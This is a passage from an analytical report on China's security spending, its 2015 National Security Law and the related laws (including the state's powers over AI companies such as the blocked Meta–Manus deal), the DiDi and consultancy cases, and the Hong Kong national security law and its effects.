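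The comparison has several problems. The American category includes firefighters, whom China now counts elsewhere, but adding all of China's planned spending on disaster prevention and emergency management, 415 billion yuan, only raises its share to 1.4 percent of GDP. The American total also reflects high crime, expensive courts and very large prisons, while China's leaves out state security and much neighbourhood surveillance. Comparing dollar amounts is worse. In 2022 China spent $214 billion at market exchange rates and America spent $497 billion, but a dollar hires many more police officers in China than in America.

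Above all, the two governments spend the money on different things. Police cost about the same per hour whether they are answering burglary calls or breaking up an unregistered labour group. Security spending as a share of GDP, which is low in China and high in America, therefore doesn't show how much either government represses people.

Comparing public order spending with defence spending has a similar weakness, because the ratio depends on the size of the military budget. Public order spending in the United States was 63 percent of national defence spending in 2024, which the U.S. Treasury's *Outlays by Function* puts at $874 billion for that fiscal year. The figure for China in 2025 was about 85 percent. The American ratio is lower because the United States spends so much on its armed forces. A peaceful country with a tiny army could spend several times as much on its police as on defence,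 and this would not be evidence that its rulers feared the public.

### What the money buys

Most of the domestic security budget is spent on staff. Local governments spent 799 billion yuan on the police in 2022, of which 523 billion went to "administrative operations", meaning wages and the daily running of offices. Another 88 billion went to general administration, 52 billion to investigations and other case work, and 22 billion, less than 3 percent of the total, to information technology.

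That last figure is surprisingly low for a country known for its surveillance cameras, and it probably understates the true amount. A further 98 billion yuan is listed under "other" police spending, and cities can pay for cameras out of their construction budgets. Police purchases of facial recognition could fall under any of these headings. Even if the true amount were three or four times as large, staff would still cost far more than machines, which gives local governments an obvious financial reason to want AI that saves labour.

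Rising wages limit what a bigger budget can do quickly. If wages and the police budget both rise by 6 percent, the force stays about the same size. Some of the budget's growth since 2012 must have gone into keeping police pay in line with pay in the rest of the economy, though the accounts don't show how much.

### When the money runs short

Local governments relied for years on selling land-use rights to developers, but that income has collapsed along with the property market. The Ministry of Finance reports that revenue in the local funds that depend largely on these sales fell by 8.2 percent in 2025, while spending from the main local budgets rose by only 0.2 percent. The central government transferred 10.2 trillion yuan to local governments that year, equal to 42 percent of what they spent from their main budgets. So although local governments do 86 percent of public security spending,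 they don't necessarily raise all of that money themselves.

The central government's budget is also under pressure. According to CSIS, interest on government debt was the fastest-growing major spending item between 2013 and 2024, rising by 321 percent. MERICS (2026), a research institute in Berlin, calculates that interest took almost a fifth of the central government's own spending in 2025. It doubts that China can afford large increases in other spending for long.

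For example, tax revenue in Yunyang, a county in Chongqing, fell by 19.8 percent in 2025, according to 云阳县财政局's *云阳县2025年财政预算执行情况和2026年财政预算的报告* (2026). Its non-tax revenue more than doubled, to 2.26 billion yuan, and made up about three quarters of what the county raised itself. Non-tax revenue includes fees and income from public assets as well as fines, so the increase doesn't prove that Yunyang's police were fining people more.

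Police in some places have imposed inflated or invented fines and seized property illegally. Sometimes they target businesses in other provinces, a practice that Chinese people call "distant-water fishing" (远洋捕捞). The country's top prosecutors began a campaign against profit-seeking law enforcement in the spring of 2025. The problem is awkward for the Party because the police are supposed to prevent grievances from growing, but were creating new ones because their local governments were short of cash. It is also bad for growth, since a factory owner who fears a raid by police from another province may well decide not to expand.

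The finance ministry requires county governments to fund basic public wellbeing, salaries and the normal running of government first. Police pay presumably counts as salaries, so officers' jobs are better protected than their equipment or overtime. The same officers investigate thefts and monitor petitioners, and a force that can't hire more people has to decide which work to neglect.

### What a flat share means

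Although political security comes first, its share of the budget did not grow, perhaps partly because the money went elsewhere. Firefighters left the category, and schools and neighbourhood offices took on security tasks at their own expense. However, not everything with "security" in its name should be added to the total. In both 2025 and 2026, the government assigned 800 billion yuan of special bonds to major national strategies and "security capacity-building in key areas". Zhu gave grain and energy as the examples of security when describing the bonds' purposes, and much of the money has gone into railways, roads and airports.

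Another possibility is that political security costs little. If 5 or 6 percent of the budget was enough to keep the Party safe, its leaders could rank political security first and still spend every extra yuan on pensions. Spending on social security and employment grew by 191 percent between 2013 and 2024, nearly twice as fast as total spending. This fits better with leaders who want a minimum level of political security than with leaders who want as much as they can get, unless they think that more police would add little.

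The central government seems to have protected public security spending while money is tight, though without giving it priority. For 2026 the Ministry of Finance itemises seven kinds of central spending and says that all except public security will have priority. It plans to increase public security spending by 5.9 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for central government spending as a whole and 10 percent for science and technology. But in 2025 the central government spent 100.4 percent of what it had planned for public security while underspending its overall budget, and the ministry promises to "guarantee funding for judicial and law enforcement work". This is weak evidence about the counties, because the central government does only about a sixth of the spending.

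The gap between provinces is better evidence that politics matters. Ordinary crime can't easily explain why Tibet spends so much more per person than Henan, or why the three sensitive places moved further ahead of the rest. The gap isn't proof, though, because Beijing has embassies and national leaders to guard, Tibet is remote and thinly populated, and Xinjiang suffered deadly attacks that any government would have tried to stop.

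None of these figures shows a clear case in which the leadership paid for political security by giving up something else it badly wanted. The hardest choices are probably made locally, and the accounts are not detailed enough to show them. A county whose police stopped investigating burglaries to keep watching petitioners would report the same police budget as a county that did the opposite.

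## The 2015 National Security Law and the laws built on it

China's legislature turned Xi's doctrine into law on 1 July 2015, about fifteen months after his speech. The National Security Law has 84 articles and took effect the same day. Most articles instruct the state to protect things such as the grain supply, the banks and the seabed, and very few give officials powers to use against particular people. Bodeen (2015), reporting on the law's passage, called it vaguely worded. The legislature has since passed narrower laws that supply the missing powers and penalties, and these already apply to companies that build AI.

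### State power first

Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which a list of things is safe. The first is 国家政权, which the Hong Kong government translates as "state power" and DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015) translates as "national regime". Next come sovereignty, unity, territory and then the welfare of the people.

In the Chinese text, these things need only be "relatively" (相对) free from danger, but DigiChina's translation omits that word. The word slightly favours the reading that the Party wants a minimum of political security, rather than as much as it can get. However, relative safety today isn't enough, because the definition also includes the ability to keep the country secure in future.

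Article 3 repeats the 2014 ranking almost word for word. Article 8 adds that security work should be coordinated with economic and social development. Neither article has a rule for when the aims conflict, so whoever is in charge decides.

Articles 4 and 5 of the National Security Law put the Party in charge of national security. Article 5 gives decisions to an unnamed "central leading body", which is the Central National Security Commission. The commission is a Party organ, so a state law gives the most important security decisions to a body outside the state. The first article in the chapter on the state's tasks begins with upholding Party leadership and goes on to preventing subversion, separatism, leaks of secrets and infiltration by foreign forces. It also commits the state to stronger checks on the use of power, but the law creates no body outside the Party to enforce them.

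The law does not mention AI. Article 34 lets the state add security tasks as the country develops, so the list of fields could grow to twenty without an amendment.

### Technology, reviews and duties

Articles 24 and 25 direct the state to develop strategic technologies that are home-grown and controllable (自主可控), and to make core networks, important infrastructure and data "secure and controllable" (安全可控). Bodeen noted that the law gave no details of how, and that foreign companies were worried. A government could want controllable technology because it feared American back doors in its routers or because it wanted to read its citizens' messages, and the phrase covers both. Article 25 also lists the spread of "harmful information" alongside hacking, so censorship counts as a form of network security.

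Article 59 provides for national security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies, internet products and services, construction projects and "other major affairs and activities". The law firm Covington warned in *National security review creates FDI hurdle* (2015) that the wide scope and vague language could leave foreign investors unsure which deals the government would review.

Article 77 requires citizens and firms to report clues about harmful acts, provide evidence truthfully, keep state secrets, and give state security agencies, the police and the military "necessary support and assistance". Article 79 also requires companies to cooperate with security measures. The law doesn't define what is necessary or explain how a company could contest a request.

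The law does contain some protections. People who lose property by helping with national security work can claim compensation, and citizens may criticise security agencies and file complaints against them. In a crisis, officials with several options must choose the one that best protects people's rights, and Article 83 limits any special restrictions on rights to what security actually requires. Lawyers in many countries would recognise these as ordinary principles of proportionality, but under this law the security agencies themselves mostly apply them.

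### How a law without penalties works

Under Article 13 of the National Security Law, people who neglect their security duties or harm national security are liable "according to the law". The penalties have to come from other laws, because this one contains no fines or prison terms. It defines national security and sets out duties, and ministries and legislators then write the detailed rules.

Article 59, for example, only provided for reviews of foreign investment. Measures that took effect in 2021 set up an office to run them, listed the sectors in which foreign buyers must notify it, and allowed it to cancel deals (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). A review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the office can extend the last stage. A foreign buyer can count as having "control" with less than half the shares if it can influence a company's staffing, finances or technology.

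Some of the family is older than the framework. The Counter-Espionage Law of November 2014 replaced a State Security Law from 1993, according to CECC's *State Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, and allowed the authorities to seal or seize property linked to harmful activities, as the Taipei Times (2014) reported. The main laws and regulations are these:

| Law or regulation | Passed | Main power |
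|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law | 2014, revised 2023 | State security officers may inspect devices, obtain data, search premises and stop suspects leaving China |
| Counter-Terrorism Law | 2015 | Telecom and internet firms must give police and state security technical access and help with decryption |
| Foreign NGO Law | 2016 | Foreign non-profit groups must register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor |
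| Cybersecurity Law | 2016, amended 2025 | Network operators must assist police and state security; operators of critical infrastructure must store important data in China |
| National Intelligence Law | 2017 | Organisations and citizens must support intelligence work |
| Data Security Law | 2021 | The state grades data by importance, reviews risky uses and controls transfers to foreign courts and police |
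| State Secrets Law | revised 2024 | Officials must also protect "work secrets" that fall short of state secrets |
| Public security penalties law | revised 2025 | Police may fine or briefly detain people for minor offences without a trial |
| Foreign Trade Law | revised 2025 | The government may restrict trade linked to activities that endanger China's security |
| Supply chain security regulations | 2026 | The government may retaliate against those who harm China's supply chains |
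| National Defence Mobilisation Law | revised 2026 | Military and civilian authorities share out the work of mobilising the country |

The recent laws and regulations vary a lot. The first major revision of the public security penalties law since it took effect in 2006 came into force in January 2026 and covers new kinds of disorderly conduct (Xinhua, *China revises public security administrative penalty law*, 2025). The revised foreign trade law followed in March and can be used against imports, exports and services (Caixin Global, *China Revises Foreign Trade Law to Include National Security*, 2025). The stated aims of the supply chain regulations include economic and social stability as well as national security (Xinhua, *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security*, 2026). The revised defence mobilisation law, which took effect in October, has 82 articles and is also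 meant to fit in with economic development (China Daily, *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities*, 2026).

Several of these laws concern trade or war, so the length of the list is weak evidence that political security takes priority. The Foreign NGO Law is much better evidence, because it makes foreign charities register with the police, while Chinese ones register with the civil affairs authorities. That makes little sense unless the government sees foreign charities as a political danger. But the leadership gave up little growth by passing the law, since charities are a tiny part of the economy.

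### What the state can demand from an AI company

China had no national law devoted to AI as of November 2026, although the government said it would speed up work on one, the business magazine Caixin reported. The nearest thing is a new Article 20 in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January. As translated by Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, it commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, training data and computing power, and also to ethical norms, risk monitoring and "security supervision". Zou Xuegeng, the legal scholar whose article Cowhig translates there, writes that the law treats AI neither as a mere danger nor as exempt from regulation. The same amendment raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). (China also has separate rules on what chatbots may say.)

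The general security laws grant stronger powers. Under the National People's Congress's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), state security officers on a counter-espionage assignment can inspect a company's electronic equipment and programs, and obtain its documents and data. They need approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above, and the company has to cooperate. The law does not mention AI models, but a trained model is a file on a server, so these powers seem to cover it. In an emergency, officers can also order a company to suspend an online service.

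The officers may use what they obtain only for counter-espionage and must keep trade secrets confidential, so the ministry could not lawfully take a company's model under these articles and use it to track wage protests. But it might not need these articles, because the National Intelligence Law contains a more general duty to support intelligence work, and the police can buy AI from companies eager to sell it.

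On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency banned Meta, the owner of Facebook, from buying the start-up Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus, which was founded by a Chinese team, makes an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. It had moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and in December that year Meta had agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. The order was one line long and gave no reasons, according to Michigan Public's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), an Associated Press report. Meta said it had complied fully with the law.

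The agency had never publicly used this review power before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. Lawyers at O’Melveny noticed that the order named the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, apparently to cover the Chinese business behind the Singapore paperwork. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the authorities were worried about technology, data and skilled staff leaving China for an American rival. In August Manus said it would become independent again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

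The government has also restricted AI workers' travel. DeepSeek, a leading AI lab, began collecting staff passports soon after its R1 model became famous in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By May 2026 the restrictions reportedly covered staff at other private firms such as Alibaba (Nusca 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Rules on outbound investment that took effect in July restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The legal basis for the earlier travel restrictions is unclear. The Counter-Espionage Law would be enough, since it allows the Ministry of State Security to stop any citizen from leaving who might cause "significant losses to national interests" once abroad, even if the ministry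 doesn't suspect them of a crime.

All these measures seem to have been aimed at the United States. They protect China's position in a technological race and are little evidence of how much the Party fears its own people. But they show that the law would do little to stop the leadership from taking control of a decisive AI capability that a Chinese company had built. The leadership can already block a foreign takeover of the company, keep its researchers in the country, and send officers to inspect its servers.

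### DiDi

The ride-hailing company DiDi sold more than $4 billion of shares in New York at the end of June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a security review and stopped the company from signing up new users. The regulator's notice, translated in DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021), cited the National Security Law.

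The regulator needed a broad law to cite because its own review rules mainly covered equipment and services bought by operators of critical networks, and did not obviously apply to a share sale by a taxi app. The government changed the rules afterwards, and since February 2022 internet platforms with data on more than a million users have had to pass a review before listing abroad. A framework law is useful in such cases because it lets an agency act before detailed rules exist.

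Seven agencies, including the Ministry of State Security and the tax authorities, sent people into DiDi, according to Shine's *Changing gears as Didi gets nod to resume new user registration*. The rules set 45 days for a review unless there were complications, but this one took more than a year, and DiDi's apps disappeared from Chinese app stores in the meantime. Shareholders voted to leave the New York Stock Exchange after the company told them, according to the South China Morning Post, that it had to do so to complete the review and return to normal business.

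On 21 July 2022 the regulator fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was more than 4 percent of its annual revenue, close to the legal ceiling of 5 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). Two of the three main laws DiDi had broken, on data security and personal information, came into force only after the review began. The regulator responded that the violations had started in 2015 and never stopped.

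Many of DiDi's violations would have been serious anywhere, and a European privacy regulator might well have fined the company too. According to the official account, translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022), DiDi took nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, collected 107 million facial recognition records without good reason, and stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers unencrypted.

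But the regulator also accused DiDi of handling data in ways that "seriously affect national security", and refused to give details because the matter touched on national security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials feared that Americans would learn where Chinese ministers travel, or had a less serious concern. The regulator also charged DiDi with 阳奉阴违, pretending to obey while doing the opposite, an expression the Party also uses about disloyal officials. DiDi had reportedly ignored warnings to delay its listing, and disobedience was clearly a large part of the offence. The regulator said it wanted each case to serve as a warning to other companies.

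DiDi's share of the market fell from 90 percent before the crackdown to 70 percent between March and August 2022, and it could register new users again only from January 2023 (Caixin Global's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users*, 2023). Its revenue fell by 19 percent in 2022, though Covid outbreaks also kept people at home that year (South China Morning Post's *Ride-hailing giant Didi Global narrows losses despite China’s cybersecurity fine*). Some of DiDi's lost customers must have gone to other Chinese companies, so the economy lost less than DiDi did. The larger loss was probably to other Chinese start-ups that had hoped to raise money in New York.

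In this case, the government fairly clearly put some kind of security, and its own authority, above the growth of a big company. It is much less clear that it was protecting political security in particular, because the evidence that would settle the matter is secret.

### The consultancy raids

In March 2023 the authorities raided and closed the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that vets companies for potential business partners, and detained five Chinese employees. In April police questioned staff of the consultancy Bain in Shanghai, and in May officers from the Ministry of State Security, the police and the market regulator visited the offices of Capvision in several cities, according to VOA's *China Raids Offices of Business Consultancy Capvision*. Capvision is an "expert network", which connects paying clients with industry insiders. State television accused it of pressing experts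 to reveal secrets, and reported that a researcher at a state company had been jailed for six years over work for Capvision, according to *China’s foreign companies on edge after ‘state secrets’ raids*.

On 26 April 2023, the legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law. The law had defined espionage as obtaining state secrets or intelligence. It now also covers "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", if someone steals it or illegally provides it for a foreign organisation. That worried consultants, who sell documents and data and can't easily know which of them relate to national interests.

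The raids came before the revised Anti-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July. The action against Capvision rested on the 2014 version, for failing to take precautions against espionage, according to Linklaters' *China strengthens enforcement under the Anti-Espionage Law*. Beijing's statistics bureau, rather than a security agency, fined Mintz that July. The fine was 10.69 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for carrying out unapproved "foreign-related statistical investigations" in 37 projects between 2019 and 2022 (CNN, 2023). The security agencies evidently had enough legal tools already. The revision made those tools easier to use and signalled the leadership's approval.

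The fine was small compared with the two years the five employees spent in detention. China released them in March 2025, while it was trying to attract top foreign executives (Wong 2025, *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies*).

Some of this looks like ordinary counter-espionage, because people who talk to expert networks can give away military secrets. The Mintz raid may have had more to do with political security. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Mintz had looked into possible forced labour in supply chains linked to Xinjiang, one of the Party's most sensitive subjects. If that was the reason for the raid, the authorities were protecting the Party from embarrassment and sanctions while other officials were trying to win back investors after the pandemic. The statistics bureau's notice neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

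### Did it drive investors away?

Foreign business groups said at the time that the crackdown had damaged investors' confidence, according to The Standard's *China releases Mintz employees after two year detention company says*. Lau reported that the EU's ambassador called it "not good news" for foreign companies. Foreign direct investment had fallen by 99 percent in three years, according to government figures released in February 2025 and cited in Saudi Gazette's *China frees staff of US consultancy firm after two years*.

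A fall of 99 percent sounds as if foreign companies had simply stopped investing. It almost certainly refers to net investment, which is new money minus the money that foreign companies take out. Suppose foreigners invest $100 billion in one year and withdraw $10 billion, and three years later they invest $60 billion and withdraw $59 billion. Net investment has fallen from $90 billion to $1 billion, or by 99 percent, but new investment has fallen by only 40 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

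The fall was still very large, but it began before the raids, so they can't explain all of it. In the same three years, China had long lockdowns and a property crash, American interest rates rose well above Chinese ones, Washington restricted technology sales and investment, and Chinese carmakers took customers from foreign ones. Any of these could have persuaded a company to take its profits home. The raids may have made the other problems worse, because a board already nervous about sanctions needs good information about its Chinese partners, and the raids made that information harder to buy.

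The leadership visibly put foreign investment at risk and probably lost some of it, but nobody can say how much. It is also unclear whether the leaders knew beforehand how much they could lose. They may have thought that a market of 1.4 billion people would keep investors coming whatever the security services did.

### The easing of March 2024

On 22 March 2024 the internet regulator relaxed its rules on sending data abroad. Under rules from 2022, a company needed a government security assessment once it had sent abroad the personal information of 100,000 people, counting from the start of the previous year. Foreign companies complained that this covered a lot of routine business. The regulator raised the threshold to a million people, counted from the start of the current year. Companies that sent the data of fewer than 100,000 people needed no procedure, and those in between could use a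 standard contract or a certificate.

The regulator also exempted some kinds of transfer, whatever their size. A hotel chain could send bookings to its headquarters, and an employer could send the staff records it needed to manage its workers. For years, companies had needed approval to export "important data" without knowing what it was. They could now assume that their data was not important unless the authorities had told them or publicly announced that it was.

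Exporting important data still required an assessment, as did exporting sensitive personal information, such as medical records or fingerprints, of 10,000 or more people. The regulator had no power to soften the Counter-Espionage Law, and less than a month earlier the legislature had tightened the law on state secrets.

The retreat shows that economic costs can limit security rules in China, which would be hard to explain if the leadership wanted as much security as it could get in every field. Officials seem to have worked out which of their rules cost a lot and protected little, and dropped those. But hotel bookings and payroll records were never much of a threat to the Party, so giving up control of them is weak evidence of what would happen if growth required a real political risk.

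Article 13 of the 2026 supply chain regulations bans anyone from collecting supply chain information in China in violation of other laws, so someone doing the work that Mintz reportedly did would be no safer today. According to CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security*, the article creates no new prohibition, but it links collecting this information to the espionage and data laws and could affect foreign companies' factory audits and the surveys of working conditions they send to Chinese suppliers.

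### Comparable laws and independent courts

Beijing defends these laws by saying that other countries do the same. When the supply chain regulations came out, a Justice Ministry official pointed out that a number of countries had passed laws to protect their own supply chains (Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026) has a translation). The United States has reviewed foreign purchases of American companies for decades through a committee called CFIUS. Zhou finds the two systems broadly comparable, since officials in both have wide discretion and look at the substance of a deal more than its form. Since January 2025, the United States has also restricted its own citizens' investments in Chinese AI. American and British law can oblige telecom and internet companies to help intelligence agencies and to keep that help secret.

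This is a good argument that reviews, secrecy and compulsory assistance are not peculiar to China. It applies less well to the definition of national security, which begins with state power and has no real counterpart in American or British law.

The main difference is who can refuse a request to search or spy on someone. In Britain, a minister's warrant to intercept someone's messages usually needs a judge's approval before it takes effect. In America, a special court approves wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the country. That court meets in secret and rarely refuses, and surveillance of foreigners abroad needs no individual warrant, so the protection is far from complete. Under China's Counter-Espionage Law, the head of a state security office approves searches by that office's own staff. The courts are no obvious remedy, because the Party commission that supervises them also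 supervises the state security ministry. Chinese people sometimes win lawsuits against local governments over land and fines, but a suit over a national security decision is much less likely to succeed.

American courts also defer to the government on national security, though not always. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Ralls sued. It could not challenge the president's judgement about security, but in 2014 an appeals court ruled that the government had violated the company's right to due process and must show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Meta has no similar recourse in China, because the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final.

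## The 2020 national security law for Hong Kong

The national security law that China's leaders imposed on Hong Kong in June 2020 forced them into a sacrifice that outsiders could see, which security laws on the mainland had seldom done. It put at risk their relations with Washington and London, a financial centre that handles much of the foreign money entering and leaving China, and their record of keeping treaties. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China had promised that Hong Kong would keep its own courts, freedoms and way of life for 50 years after Britain returned it in 1997.

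The Basic Law, the city's constitution, put that promise into practice. Its Article 23 required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession and subversion. The local government tried in 2003, but gave up after about half a million people marched against the bill.

### How Beijing came to write the law

In 2019 Hong Kong's chief executive, Carrie Lam, proposed a bill to allow the extradition of suspects to the mainland, and enormous marches followed. By the time she withdrew it in the autumn, protesters were also demanding free elections and an inquiry into police violence. Most protesters were peaceful, but some wrecked the legislature's chamber, blocked roads and threw petrol bombs. Police arrested 10,286 people, aged 11 to 87, according to *Repentant protesters will be given priority case review, minister says* (Cheng, 2026). That November democrats won control of 17 of the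 18 district councils. The result may have worried Beijing more than the protesters' violence did, because the city was due to elect its legislature the following September.

China's national legislature decided on 28 May 2020 that its Standing Committee would write a security law for Hong Kong. According to Brand Hong Kong's *Law on Safeguarding National Security in Hong Kong*, the committee passed the law on 30 June and added it to an annex of the Basic Law, which made it apply in the city the same day. Hong Kong's legislature had no vote on it. Residents first saw the text when it took effect at 11 p.m., according to the campaign group Human Rights in China.

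### Four offences and special rules for trials

The law creates four offences: secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces. Each carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. *The Law of the People's Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), in the Hong Kong government's official translation, makes secession a crime "whether or not by force". Subversion requires force or "other unlawful means", and includes seriously disrupting the work of the Hong Kong government and undermining the basic system laid down in China's constitution. Since 2018, the constitution has called the Party's leadership the defining feature of that system. Collusion includes asking a foreign government for sanctions. Article 38 extends the law to acts committed abroad by people who don't live in Hong Kong.

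Under Articles 4 and 5, human rights must be respected and suspects presumed innocent, but the procedural rules favour the prosecution. Hong Kong courts normally grant bail unless there is a good reason to refuse it, but Article 42 forbids bail unless the judge has grounds to believe that the suspect "will not continue to commit acts endangering national security". The word "continue" implies that the suspect has already committed such acts.

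The chief executive chooses which judges may hear national security cases, for a year at a time, and must remove any who say or do something that endangers national security. The judiciary then assigns judges from that list to particular trials. The justice secretary can replace a jury with three judges. If a case raises the question of whether an act involves national security, the chief executive decides, and the court must accept the decision. A local security committee, which the chief executive chairs and Beijing supervises, works in secret, and nobody can challenge its decisions in court.

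Beijing also opened a security office in the city, with staff from mainland agencies. Hong Kong's courts have no jurisdiction over what the staff do on duty, and its police can't search their vehicles. The office can take over a case in three situations, such as when the case has complicated foreign links, and send it to mainland prosecutors and a mainland court. It is not publicly known to have used that power in the law's first five years. The Standing Committee in Beijing has the final say on what the law means, and it issued an interpretation in December 2022, after Hong Kong's top court had let the publisher Jimmy Lai hire a British barrister.

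Hong Kong passed its own security law, the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, under Article 23 in March 2024. Beijing had already rewritten the election rules so that only "patriots" could stand and voters directly chose just 20 of the 90 legislators. The legislature approved the bill unanimously within two weeks. The ordinance covers treason, insurrection, sabotage, state secrets and working with "external forces". It also raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if the offender worked with an external force, and allowed police to hold suspects for much longer before charging them.

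### Arrests, trials and closures

By early April 2026 police had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security. Prosecutors had charged 208 of them and courts had convicted 180, according to Ministry of State Security figures in 香港中通社's *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026), a news agency report. The ministry says the law targets a tiny minority. The numbers are small for a city of 7.5 million people, but those arrested include most of the best-known opposition politicians.

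In July 2020 more than 600,000 people voted in an unofficial primary to choose opposition candidates for the legislature. The organisers hoped to win a majority, vote down the budget and so force the chief executive to resign, a sequence the Basic Law provides for. Prosecutors charged 47 people with conspiracy to commit subversion. The judges ruled that blocking the budget regardless of its contents would be an abuse of power, and therefore an unlawful means of subverting the state.

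Forty-five of the 47 defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, and received prison sentences of four years and two months to ten years. The judges acquitted the other two. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal dismissed every appeal, including the government's against one of the acquittals (香港中通社, *香港“35+顛覆案”11人申終極上訴許可 下周頒布決定*, 2026). In August it allowed 11 defendants to approach the top court, according to *In the courts* by the local blogger biglychee (2026). The top court set a hearing for 10 December on whether to take the case (The Witness, *47人案｜11被告申請終極上訴許可 終院排期12.10聆訊*, 2026).

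Jimmy Lai founded *Apple Daily*, the city's main pro-democracy newspaper, which closed in June 2021 after the authorities froze its money. His trial began in December 2023. Two years later the judges convicted him of two conspiracies to collude with foreign forces and one to publish seditious material, according to 凤凰网's *香港政府申请：将反中乱港分子黎智英1.27亿涉案资产充公* (2026). In February 2026 they sentenced him to 20 years in prison, the harshest penalty so far under the law. Lai, who is 79, decided not to appeal.

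The government now also wants more than HK$120 million of Jimmy Lai's assets, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026). The claim covers the balances of 63 bank accounts, shares in 17 companies and his bail deposits. The government's lawyer told the court on 30 November that the government was cutting off a source of funding for crimes against national security. Lai's lawyer called the seizure an extra punishment, and the judges put off their ruling for up to six months, according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026).

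The prosecution of the Hong Kong Alliance is the best evidence that political security in the narrow sense is at stake. The group held a candlelight vigil every year for those killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and called for an end to one-party rule. In August 2026 a court found two of its leaders guilty of inciting subversion, and a third had pleaded guilty. *‘Hong Kong Alliance’ found guilty of inciting subversion* (Chen, 2026) reports that the chief executive, John Lee, justified the prosecution by saying that the group had spread hatred of the Communist Party and the central government. Front Line Defenders' *Chow Hang-tung reaffirms commitment to human rights and democracy ahead of sentencing* describes one of the leaders as a lawyer convicted for peaceful advocacy.

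Many organisations closed without a trial. The teachers' union, which had about 95,000 members, and the main independent trade union federation disbanded in 2021. In December that year, 200 national security police raided the news site Stand News and arrested journalists and board members, according to ChinaFile's *Arrest Data Show National Security Law Has Dealt a Hard Blow* (2022). The site shut the same day. The Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve in December 2025.

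### What it cost

The United States stopped treating Hong Kong as separate from China for most trade purposes, and in August 2020 imposed sanctions on Carrie Lam and ten other officials. Lam later said she kept piles of cash at home because no bank would serve her. Britain, Canada, Australia and several other countries suspended their extradition treaties with the city. Britain also opened a visa route to millions of Hong Kong people, and more than 150,000 had moved to Britain by early 2025. Hong Kong's population fell by well over 100,000 between 2019 and 2022, though strict pandemic rules also drove some people out. It has since recovered, partly because visa schemes for skilled workers attracted mainlanders.

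The effect on business is harder to measure. The listing totals since 2023 come from 东方财富网's *前11个月香港新上市公司共130家、募资4102.86亿港元 同比分别增加39.8%和57.3%* (2026), and the headquarters totals come from InvestHK's *Hong Kong* (2025). Earlier totals come from the stock exchange and the government.

| Year | Money raised by new share listings (HK$ billion) | Regional headquarters of outside companies |
|---|---|---|
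| 2019 | about 314 | 1,541 |
| 2020 | about 400 | 1,504 |
| 2021 | about 330 | 1,457 |
| 2022 | about 105 | 1,411 |
| 2023 | 46 | 1,340 |
| 2024 | 88 | 1,410 |
| 2025 | about 287 | 1,510 |
| 2026, to November | 410 | – |

Listings boomed for a year and a half after the law took effect, then collapsed in 2022, when American interest rates rose and Beijing was still restraining its technology companies. The law therefore doesn't explain the slump well, and for the same reason the recovery is weak evidence that the law was good for business. The number of regional headquarters fell steadily from 2019 to 2023, which fits the critics' account better, but Hong Kong's borders were nearly closed for much of that time.

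Hong Kong ranked first in the world for new listings in 2025, according to the head of its exchange (quoted in Liu, *HK IPO fundraising reaches $41b, as another record expected in 2026*, 2026). The accountancy firm EY expects new listings to raise more than HK$430 billion in 2026, and by its count technology companies have raised about half of the money so far (Xinhua, *Hong Kong IPO proceeds set to hit 5-year high in 2026*, 2026). Much of the growth comes from mainland companies already listed on a mainland exchange (刘, *报告预计今年香港IPO集资额居全球第二 “A+H”上市仍为重要动力*, 2026). After what happened to DiDi, such companies have good reason to choose Hong Kong over New York.

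Hong Kong had a record 11,070 companies with parent companies outside the city in 2025, up 11 percent in a year, and the mainland was the largest source (*HK the top choice for firms* (2026)). Their staff grew by only 3 percent, to 509,000, according to the Hong Kong government, so many of the new companies must be small. Business came back, but the city now depends more on the mainland than it did in 2019.

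### Two accounts of the law

In an article for the law's sixth anniversary, the Ministry of State Security described security as an amulet for Hong Kong rather than a constraint. As evidence, it cited the city's first place in a ranking of free economies, its third place among financial centres and its low crime. When the law passed, 53 countries backed it at the UN Human Rights Council and 27 criticised it.

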